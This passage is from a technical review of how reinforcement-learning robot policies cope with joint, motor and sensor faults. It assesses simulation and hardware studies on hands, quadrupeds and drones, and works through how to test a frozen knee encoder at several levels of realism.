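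For the nine joints of D'Claw, this greedy search needs 17 evaluations to choose a pair, compared with 36 for trying every pair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss the worst pair. Suppose that losing joint A lowers the score by 50 points, while losing B or C alone lowers it by only 10 because each can compensate for the other. Losing both B and C might lower it by 95, but the search picks A first and never tries that pair. The search also chooses only which joints freeze, and the angle at which they freeze is random.

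The comparison policy was trained with the same learning algorithm, SAC, but without damage. On D'Claw, Yang and colleagues tested every pair of damaged joints ten times in simulation and ten times on the real hand. A trial succeeded if the hand turned the valve by more than 170 degrees. The policy trained with damage worked with most pairs and did about as well on the real hand as in simulation. The comparison policy relied heavily on six of the nine joints and usually failed when one of them froze.

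This is good evidence that training on joint damage helps a policy cope with joint damage. The simulated comparison isolates that effect better than the hardware one because the ordinary policy transferred badly to the real hand. In a separate test with single damaged joints, the ordinary policy couldn't turn the real valve even when the hand was intact. The valve's position and dynamics differed from the simulation, and the hand had no camera, so damage may not explain all of the policy's poor performance on the real hand.

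The same problem weakens the claim about noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to the actions on the real hand, the policy trained with damage succeeded in 23 of 30 episodes and the ordinary one in 3 of 30. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the experiment has no noise-free runs for comparison, so the ordinary policy might have done just as badly without noise. The evidence that the method eases the transfer to hardware is encouraging, but it comes from one hand and one task.

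The D'Kitty results come from simulation only, although a reader of the paper's summary might think both robots were real. D'Kitty had to walk to within half a metre of a target with one or two damaged joints. This is harder than turning a valve, because a hand can stop using a damaged finger, while a quadruped still needs the damaged leg for balance. Training with damage again raised the success rate.

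Even if the noise result is sound, it doesn't support the coverage argument. It suggests that practice with faults helps a policy handle noise, but a tester who has run only noise tests needs evidence that a policy that handles noise will also handle faults.

### Covering the fault is not enough

Yang and colleagues' training produced a successful policy only when the policy was told which joints were damaged. They assumed that a real robot can diagnose itself correctly, and didn't test late or mistaken diagnoses. In their joint-health experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found that training with weak joints helped much less than combining that training with an estimate of each joint's health.

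*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a simulated quadruped that carries a robot arm. The full system estimates which leg joint is faulty and adjusts the robot's posture to compensate. With one motor completely dead, the robot stayed up in 80.8% of trials on average, compared with 52.5% without the fault estimator and 29.4% with an earlier controller that had no special handling for faults. In one test, the estimator found the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds.

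A policy can train on a fault and still handle it badly, because the same response has to work for many different robots. For example, a frozen left knee and a frozen right knee may call for opposite corrections, so a policy that can't tell which knee is frozen has to compromise.

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAC with a robust version trained with faults. The table gives their average returns on three simulated robots, with ordinary SAC first.

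| Fault | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors weaker | 3,612 / 3,093 | 4,542 / 5,278 | 8,168 / 11,620 |
| More joint damping | 5,093 / 3,491 | 3,816 / 4,001 | 10,108 / 12,597 |
| More friction with the ground | 11,958 / 12,315 | 3,796 / 3,528 | 11,099 / 14,694 |

Training with faults raised the return in six of the nine cases and lowered it in three. Some of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but the gains on Humanoid and the losses on HalfCheetah under weak motors and extra damping are large. The motor fault weakened every joint equally, so the table provides no evidence about a single dead motor.

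In another test, Jayasinghe and colleagues let the robot run normally before introducing a fault outside the training range. The robust policy's return collapsed and stayed low. Their own method, which learns corrections while the robot runs, recovered much of the lost return. They had an interest in showing that the older approach fails, and a single chosen fault can't show how often it does. Still, this is the kind of failure we would expect from the coverage argument.

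When a policy learns from recorded data, robustness to false observations may prepare it especially poorly for weak motors. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) points out that, for the policy to learn to handle a fault, the recordings would have to include actions already adapted to that fault, along with their results. Recordings of a healthy robot don't include these. A programmer can add noise to the recorded observations, but can't use them to work out how the robot would have moved with a dead motor.

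Some evidence does suggest that robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to another. In the Hopper tests by Chen and colleagues, the online method that performed best under false observations also performed best under altered actions. But none of those tests disabled an individual joint.

### The case for broad perturbation

Engineers cannot list every fault in advance, so a policy trained only on listed faults is exposed to all the others. Training on a broad range of perturbations can help because premise 2 concerns a fault's effects, and a fault nobody has thought of may still affect the robot much like a perturbation the policy was trained on.

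Two experiments on real robots support the idea that training with perturbations can help a policy handle unfamiliar conditions. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a policy trained on flat ground without any randomization fell in nine of ten trials on a slope. A policy trained with random friction and some random robot properties, but no slopes, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid with modified feet and extra batteries was tested on a soft gym mat, outside its training conditions. For every random seed used in training, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization collapsed, while those trained with joint torque perturbations walked steadily.

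None of these robots had a broken part, so extending the results from soft mats to hardware faults is an inference, though a reasonable one for some faults. A motor that delivers 16 Nm instead of 20 has the same effect at that moment as a perturbation of −4 Nm, and a policy trained with lasting torque errors of that size may well cope. But perturbing the torques does not train the policy to handle an encoder that has stopped reporting the joint's movement.

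Zhang, Wang and Boedecker propose making the set of perturbations widest where the policy is most sensitive. In their example, a particle moves diagonally towards a target, and the set allows more variation in friction along the axis that matters more for reaching it. They expect this to help with perturbations that nobody specified. However, the widths depend on how the expected return responds to a *small* change. If a robot normally uses 60% of a motor's maximum torque, lowering the maximum by 5% has no effect, so the method would assign the maximum a width of zero, even though losing half of it could make the robot fall.

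Even for a fault on the list, the severity tested also matters. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a robot boat that succeeded in every trial with a 10% or 30% loss of thrust on one side. With a 50% loss, it missed its target on the first approach in one case, and its success rate in the field dropped to 0.93. The trials at 30% could not have shown that performance would decline only mildly at 50%.

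Training with broad perturbations improves the odds that a policy will survive faults that engineers did not anticipate, so it is worth including if the policy still performs acceptably on a robot without faults. The size of the improvement can't be calculated, because nobody knows which effects of those faults the training perturbations cover. For an anticipated fault, engineers can prepare the policy better by simulating that fault directly, one joint or sensor at a time.

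## What happens when policies meet faults on real machines?

Three teams reported in 2026 that legged robots running policies trained entirely in simulation could keep working after leg joints stopped responding. The results are encouraging, but two of the teams switched off joints that worked, and the third probably did the same. Only one team counted its trials, and none reported testing a comparison policy on the real robot. An older experiment used a physically damaged robot, and two collections of recorded flights help show how closely simulated faults resemble faults on a real machine.

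### A heavy quadruped with a limp knee

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* uses Kyon, a 68 kg quadruped. A heavy robot has less torque to spare than a small one and can't regain its balance by taking quick steps. The policy therefore controls the rhythm of the robot's steps, normally 1.25 cycles per second, as well as the 12 target angles.

The researchers trained the policy on 8,192 simulated robots, which walked over pyramids with steps 4 to 12 cm high. In each episode, one randomly chosen motor weakened at a random moment. At the start of training, the weakened motor kept 25% of its strength. Each time a robot still followed its speed commands well, the program lowered that motor's remaining strength by 1.25 percentage points, so a motor needed at least 20 good episodes to reach zero.

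The policy's inputs don't identify the failed joint. During training, a second network compresses the true state of every joint into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to reproduce that list from its last three observations. The researchers trained each version of the method five times and tested every policy on 1,024 simulated robots on uneven ground. The full method came closest to an ideal policy that was given the identity of the failed joint. In a separate test of the history length, adding one earlier observation gave most of the benefit. That makes sense for a limp joint, which is recognizable within a step or two because it doesn't move towards its target.

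Knee faults were generally the hardest. After a knee fault, the simulated robot often switched to walking on the other three legs, whereas after a hip fault it could still use the damaged leg for balance.

The real Kyon walked on flat ground and kept going after its rear-left knee lost all torque. A software command produced the fault by scaling the knee's torque, as in training. The robot had no terrain sensing, so the researchers gave the policy zeros in place of the ground heights. They report no falls, trial count or comparison policy for the real robot. The demonstration shows that the policy can handle a limp knee on a flat floor, but not how reliably. The results on uneven ground come only from simulation.

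### Separate experts for separate faults

In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) gave a Unitree Go2 several small control networks, called experts. Each expert handles one condition: a healthy robot, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, or two failed hind legs. Another network uses recent sensor readings to identify the condition and activate the matching expert.

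In simulation, they compared this design with a single PPO network on 8,192 robots. The two did about equally well on healthy robots, but the experts earned higher rewards when legs failed. The gap was largest when both hind legs failed and the robot had to drag its body along the ground. Dragging has little in common with trotting, so a single network has to learn two very different skills with the same weights. Experts with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single network with 128. The comparison used rewards, so it doesn't measure how many robots reached their destinations.

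Turrisi and colleagues ran one continuous demonstration on the real Go2. The healthy robot first crossed rocky terrain. They then deactivated both hind legs, and the robot pulled itself back to the start over flat ground with its front legs. After reactivating the hind legs, they disabled only the left one and sent the robot over the rocks again on three legs. The disabled legs were not damaged, since they worked again a few minutes later. Turrisi and colleagues gave no count of repeated runs and did not compare against the single network on hardware.

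The design also scales poorly with the number of faults. Each expert learns only from the simulated robots that have its fault, and Turrisi and colleagues used more than 16,000 robots to give each of the four conditions about 4,000. Covering every failure of one or two legs would take 11 conditions: healthy, four single-leg failures and six two-leg failures. At the same rate, that would require about 45,000 simulated robots, although left-right symmetry could reduce the number. If a fault has no expert, such as a failed front leg together with a failed hind leg, the robot can only choose among experts trained for other conditions.

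### A quadruped that carries an arm

The best hardware evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, whose Go2 carries a robot arm. An arm makes leg faults more dangerous because the robot tilts its body to reach things. If it leans towards an object on its front right and the front-right leg is faulty, its weight moves onto a leg that can't support it.

Their system limits such leaning. When the simulated robot reached towards the front left with its front-left calf joint at 25% strength, that leg carried 20% of the robot's weight, compared with about 30% without the posture adjustment. Most training episodes with faults weakened all three motors of one leg to at most a quarter of their strength. The policy never trained on locked joints.

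The real robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table. Zhong and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of fault and table height, 180 in all. Each cell of the results table shows how often the robot stayed up, followed by how often it also placed the object.

| Table height | Weak joint | Joint without torque | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
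| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

The robot stayed upright in 164 of the 180 trials and finished the task in 139. The highest table was the hardest because the robot had to tilt its body far upwards to reach it, and the posture adjustment limited that tilt. At that height, the robot often stayed upright but failed to place the object, which is a reasonable trade-off if a fall would break the arm.

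With a locked joint, the robot survived 14 of 20 trials at 90 cm. Zhong and colleagues write that the system "guarantees" 70% survival in this condition, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. Pooling the three heights gives more precise estimates. The robot stayed up in 98% of trials with a weak joint, 92% with a joint without torque and 83% with a locked one.

These results don't establish that locking is the worst fault, because the joint may have changed along with the type of fault. The paper's examples are a weak hip, a thigh joint without torque and a locked calf. In simulation, calf joints were the hardest to lose, and the robot survived 67% to 69% of runs with a calf without torque, compared with about 85% with a locked calf. If the examples cover all the counted trials, those trials didn't include the hardest simulated fault. The paper's pictures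 show the real robot recovering from the loss of a calf joint while walking, but this is a demonstration without a count.

The hardware trials did not include an earlier controller with no special handling for faults, which had done much worse in simulation. They also included no counted trials with a healthy robot, so we can't tell how many of the 41 unfinished tasks were due to the fault and how many to a slippery gripper or an awkwardly placed object.

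Zhong and colleagues define their faults as software changes. A weak joint receives a fraction of its torque, and a locked joint's target angle stays within 0.05 radians of a fixed position. They don't describe how they produced the faults on the real robot, but they mention no physical damage, so they probably used the same software changes.

### What a commanded fault leaves out

A commanded fault on a real robot is still a much harder test than the same fault in a simulator. The leg has its true weight and friction, the foot lands on a real floor, and the policy works with real delays and noisy sensors. The fault is also repeatable and needs no repair, which made 180 trials practical, but it imitates only one effect of a broken part.

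The biggest omission is probably sensor failure. When software sets a knee's torque to zero, the knee encoder still works, so the policy still receives readings that differ from the joint's target. All three systems use such readings to recognize faults. On many robots, the motor, its encoder and its controller share one housing and one cable, so a real failure could also remove or corrupt the angle reading, the fault detector's best evidence. Yang and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments with D'Claw by setting the angle reading of a damaged joint to zero.

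The mechanical state of the joint can also differ. A motor with no current turns fairly freely, but one whose windings have shorted together acts as a brake, and its resistance grows with speed. A knee with this fault would fold slowly under the robot's weight and lag when the leg swings forward, rather than going limp or locking. None of the three studies tested anything similar.

A joint locked in software is still held by a working motor, so it gives a little under load, unlike a joint with a jammed gearbox. A real gearbox may also jam at an angle no tester would have chosen.

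A commanded fault leaves the other 11 motors running, but a real short circuit might blow a fuse or make the protective software shut down the whole robot.

The trials still provide some evidence about breakage. Commanding zero torque closely matches a fault in which a winding breaks and the motor stops producing torque but its encoder still works. An engineer who wants to rely on these results therefore needs to know how the joint fails in practice.

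### A robot with a missing leg

Physical damage has been studied for longer in research on robots that learn after being damaged. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) worked with a real six-legged robot. One of their examples is a robot that has lost an entire leg. Removing a leg takes away its weight and foothold and shifts the robot's centre of mass, effects that changing a motor command cannot reproduce.

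Their method doesn't need to know what is broken. It works in four steps:

1. Before the mission, a simulation of the *intact* robot produces a collection of hundreds of different movements.
2. After the damage, a planner picks the movement that seems most likely to bring the robot closer to its target without hitting an obstacle.
3. The robot carries out the movement for about three seconds and measures where it has ended up.
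4. A statistical model uses the difference between the expected and the actual position to correct its predictions for the other movements, and the planner chooses again.

Suppose a movement that should carry the robot 20 cm forward carries it only 10 cm and turns it to the left. The model then predicts that similar movements will also veer left, and the planner can choose one that veers right to compensate. With an earlier method, Intelligent Trial and Error, a damaged six-legged robot had learned to walk again within about a dozen attempts and two minutes, but the method assumed that each attempt began from the same state. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues removed that requirement, and they report that, without human help, their robot recovered most of its ability to walk.

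The method assumes that movements which hardly use the damaged part work about as well as before. A six-legged robot has plenty of these movements, but a quadruped has fewer because most of its gaits need all four legs. The method also assumes that the robot knows its surroundings, and it takes up to a minute to compute each new movement. A six-legged robot can usually stand still for that long, but a trotting quadruped whose knee fails has to react before it hits the ground.

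The two approaches could work together. A policy trained on faults would keep the robot upright in the first seconds, and trial and error could then improve its walking, even if nobody had simulated that kind of damage.

### From a wrapper to a field log

Several tests fall between a wrapper and a damaged robot. Each adds real parts to the loop and gives the tester less control.

| Level | What it adds | What is still missing |
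|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | A changed observation or action | The fault's effects inside the robot |
| Edited physics | The effect on forces and motion | The robot's own software |
| Software-in-the-loop | The real control program and its messages | Real circuit boards and cables |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real control electronics and their timing | Real motors, sensors and ground |
| Induced fault on the robot | The whole machine in the real world | The natural cause and timing of the fault |
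| Field log | Faults that arose in ordinary use | Any choice of fault, and any other policy |

In a software-in-the-loop test, the Kyon researchers connected their simulator to XBot2, the program that carries messages between the policy and the motors on the real robot. XBot2 ran in a separate process 1,000 times a second, without waiting for the policy or the simulator. The policy had never trained with such irregular timing, but it still climbed unfamiliar stairs with a limp hip and walked backwards over ramps of up to 13 degrees with a limp knee. This is modest evidence because the results are examples rather than success rates, but it helps rule out irregular timing as a cause of failure before the policy runs on the 68 kg robot.

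Carmakers use induced faults more formally. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lists fault injection among its test methods and recommends it more strongly where a failure would be more dangerous. One purpose is to trigger safety mechanisms that normal driving never activates. A robot could pass such a test by detecting a failed encoder and sitting down, so passing wouldn't show that it can keep walking.

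### The same faults at three levels

*RflyMAD* (Le, Jin and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of drone flights that allows a direct comparison between levels. It contains 2,566 flights with software-in-the-loop, 2,566 with hardware-in-the-loop and 497 in the open air. The software-in-the-loop flights ran entirely on one computer, while the hardware-in-the-loop flights used a real autopilot board to fly a simulated drone. The board's own sensors would have measured a motionless board on a desk, so Le and colleagues blocked them and supplied simulated readings.

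Every fault was induced by a parameter that multiplied a motor command or sensor reading, or was added to it as noise or an offset. In the real flights, the autopilot's firmware applied this parameter, so a "motor fault" was a healthy motor receiving a reduced command, much like the weak motors that a wrapper produces.

Of the 497 real flights, 231 had motor faults, 182 had sensor faults and 84 had none. The simulated flights also include damaged propellers, low battery voltage, lost loads and wind (which this report calls a disturbance), none of which were tested in the real flights. Severe faults are also rarer in the real flights, because crashing drones is expensive.

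Le and colleagues then asked whether a fault detector trained on simulated flights would work on real ones. The detector, a small neural network, had to decide whether one motor of a hovering drone had lost up to 15% of its thrust. Its 12 inputs were the drone's velocity, rotation rate, acceleration and orientation, each in three dimensions. Half of the samples were faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

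| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | 97% |
| Software-in-the-loop | Real flights | 63% |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real flights | 55.9% |
| Software-in-the-loop, plus 40 real samples | Real flights | 96% |
| Hardware-in-the-loop, plus 40 real samples | Real flights | 95.8% |

The two kinds of simulation were almost interchangeable, but neither prepared the detector for real flights. With 140 real test samples, 55.9% is hardly distinguishable from guessing, and the difference between 63% and 55.9% could be chance. Using a real autopilot board therefore did not measurably narrow the gap between simulation and real flight.

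Part of the reason may be that Le and colleagues used the simulator's exact motion data for the simulated flights but the autopilot's own log, with its sensor and estimation errors, for the real ones. The move from simulation to reality therefore also made the detector's measurements less accurate. Using autopilot logs at every level would make the comparison fairer to the hardware-in-the-loop simulation. The fault was also faint, because an autopilot responds to a drone's tilt by sending the weak motor a stronger command, so a small loss of thrust has little effect on the motion.

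Adding 40 real samples to the 400 simulated ones raised the accuracy to about 96%, and methods designed to adapt a detector to new data raised it to 97–99%. Le and colleagues conclude that simulated data can replace roughly 40% of the real data. That figure may be optimistic, because they drew the samples at random and don't mention keeping samples from the same flight together, so the detector may have been trained and tested on moments from the same flight. Still, it is plausible that simulation can provide most of the examples if somebody collects at least a few on the real machine.

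### Faults in the air

*ALFA* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) provides recordings from a model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan. The processed part covers 47 autonomous flights. The engine lost all power in 23 of them, one or more control surfaces (the rudder, elevator or ailerons) stuck in 14, and there was no fault in the other 10.

Keipour and colleagues also created faults by command, adding four settings to the autopilot that could switch off the engine or hold a control surface in one position. A safety pilot stood by, and the engine and control surfaces worked again as soon as he took over. The processed flights exclude the most dangerous faults, such as an elevator stuck all the way down.

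The recordings after a fault are short because the safety pilot protected the aeroplane. The flights contain 13 minutes of data after a fault, compared with 66 minutes of normal flight. After an engine failure, the average recording lasts less than 16 seconds, which is too short to show whether the aeroplane would have glided on safely or crashed.

Both collections are meant to help engineers build fault detectors, and they work well for that because the time and type of each fault are known. They contain almost no evidence about how a learned policy would cope, because conventional control software flew the aircraft. An engineer can feed the recorded readings to a policy and check whether its first few commands are sensible. But a different policy would have sent different commands after the fault, and the aircraft would have moved differently, so the later readings no longer match the flight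 that policy would have produced.

The recordings are more useful for checking a simulator. If an engineer simulates the same aircraft with the same controller and the same fault, the simulated motion should resemble the recorded motion. When it does, the simulated fault affects the aircraft's motion in roughly the same way as the real one, which makes tests of a new policy against it more convincing.

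### One knee encoder at every level

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the connector of one knee encoder has worn out on a robot like Kyon. Just after the foot lands, as the knee bends under the robot's weight at 1 radian per second, the encoder's reading freezes for 100 milliseconds and then resumes.

The policy runs 50 times a second, so the tester's wrapper holds the old knee angle for five steps to simulate a 0.1-second freeze. By the end, the held angle is wrong by 0.1 radians. Kyon's observation contains this angle twice, relative to a default position and relative to the target, along with the foot position, which the robot calculates from the joint angles. The wrapper has to freeze the knee's contribution to all three. Even then, the simulated leg behaves almost normally, because its joint controller still uses the true angle.

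**Edited physics.** The tester now passes the frozen angle to the simulated joint controller as well. With Kyon's settings, in radians and newton-metres, the controller computes:

torque = 300 × (target angle − measured angle) − 10 × joint speed

After 100 milliseconds, a controller with a working angle sensor would have measured the extra 0.1 radians of bending and would resist it with 30 Nm more torque, plus 10 Nm to oppose the motion itself. A frozen reading hides the bending, and if the robot calculates speed from successive angles, it also gives a speed of zero, so both contributions vanish. The knee then lacks 40 Nm of support while it carries the robot's weight, an effect that did not appear in the wrapper test.

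**Software-in-the-loop.** A signal that returns after a dropout may do more harm than the dropout itself. If the measured angle jumps by 0.1 radians between readings and the robot's software calculates speed every millisecond, the result is 100 radians per second, and the damping term produces a torque command of 1,000 Nm. A filter or a torque limit would reduce this spike, but the tester has to run the robot's real software to find out by how much. The spike doesn't appear in a basic simulator because the physics engine supplies the true speed.

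**Hardware-in-the-loop** testing puts the real control board and data line on a bench, where the tester can interrupt the encoder's messages and see how the board reacts. The board might repeat the last value, report an error or switch the motor off after a few missed messages. If it switches the motor off, the knee goes limp, which is a different fault from a frozen sensor. The encoder is still simulated, like the sensors in the drone tests, so this test doesn't include the worn connector either.

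**Induced fault.** The robot now walks in a harness. The tester can freeze the encoder's reading by command, or fit a switch into its cable and open it for 100 milliseconds. The switch is more realistic because the electronics must handle a real loss of signal. A worn connector is more realistic still. The robot's own movements determine when contact breaks, so the fault will be different on every run, and a fair comparison between two policies would need many more trials.

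Field logs from a robot whose connector failed in ordinary use show when contact broke, for how long, and which other signals disappeared at the same time. But the true knee angle while the encoder was frozen is unknown unless a second sensor or a video recorded it.

An engineer doesn't have to work through these levels in order. She can return to the wrapper with better numbers from a field log. If a bench test reveals something unexpected, such as a board that switches the motor off, she can go back to the physics model and test the policy with a limp knee.

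### Setting the severity from logs

Testers often guess how strong to make a perturbation, which makes the resulting score hard to interpret. A policy that fails at the third of four severity levels may be adequate if the real robot never faces anything above the first.

In their tests of π0.5, the policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues plotted performance against severity and marked on each curve the operating point measured on the real platform. Readers can then see whether the real machine operates on the flat part of the curve or close to a drop. Because the mark describes normal operation, it can set a realistic level for everyday delays or noise, but setting one for a failing part requires a separate log of that part.

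Suppose that a quadruped with the worn knee connector has walked for 50 hours and logged 200 interruptions. Half of them were shorter than 8 milliseconds, 95% were shorter than 60, and the longest lasted 300. (All these figures are invented.) At 50 observations a second, they translate into the following tests:

| Interruption in the log | Steps with a frozen reading |
|---|---|
| Typical, 8 ms | At most 1, and often none |
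| Long, 60 ms | 3 |
| Longest, 300 ms | 15 |
| Twice the longest, 600 ms | 30 |

The log also shows that the fault is rare. At four interruptions an hour, only about one in every 45 20-second episodes would contain one, so it is more efficient to force an interruption in every episode and allow for its rarity afterwards. By comparison, the hardest level of the benchmark by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues can leave about half of all readings stuck at any moment. A policy could fail at that level and still be safe on this robot, or pass a milder random test and still fall on this robot if the interruptions all come just as the foot lands. The tester should therefore copy the timing of the interruptions from the log as well as their duration.

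The last row of the table is a safety margin. If the interruptions in the next 50 hours follow the same pattern, there is an even chance that one of them will be longer than any in the first 50. A worn connector is also likely to get worse. The log may also understate the problem. If an interruption brings the robot down or cuts the power to its computer, the recording can end before the signal returns, so the longest interruptions are the most likely to be missing.
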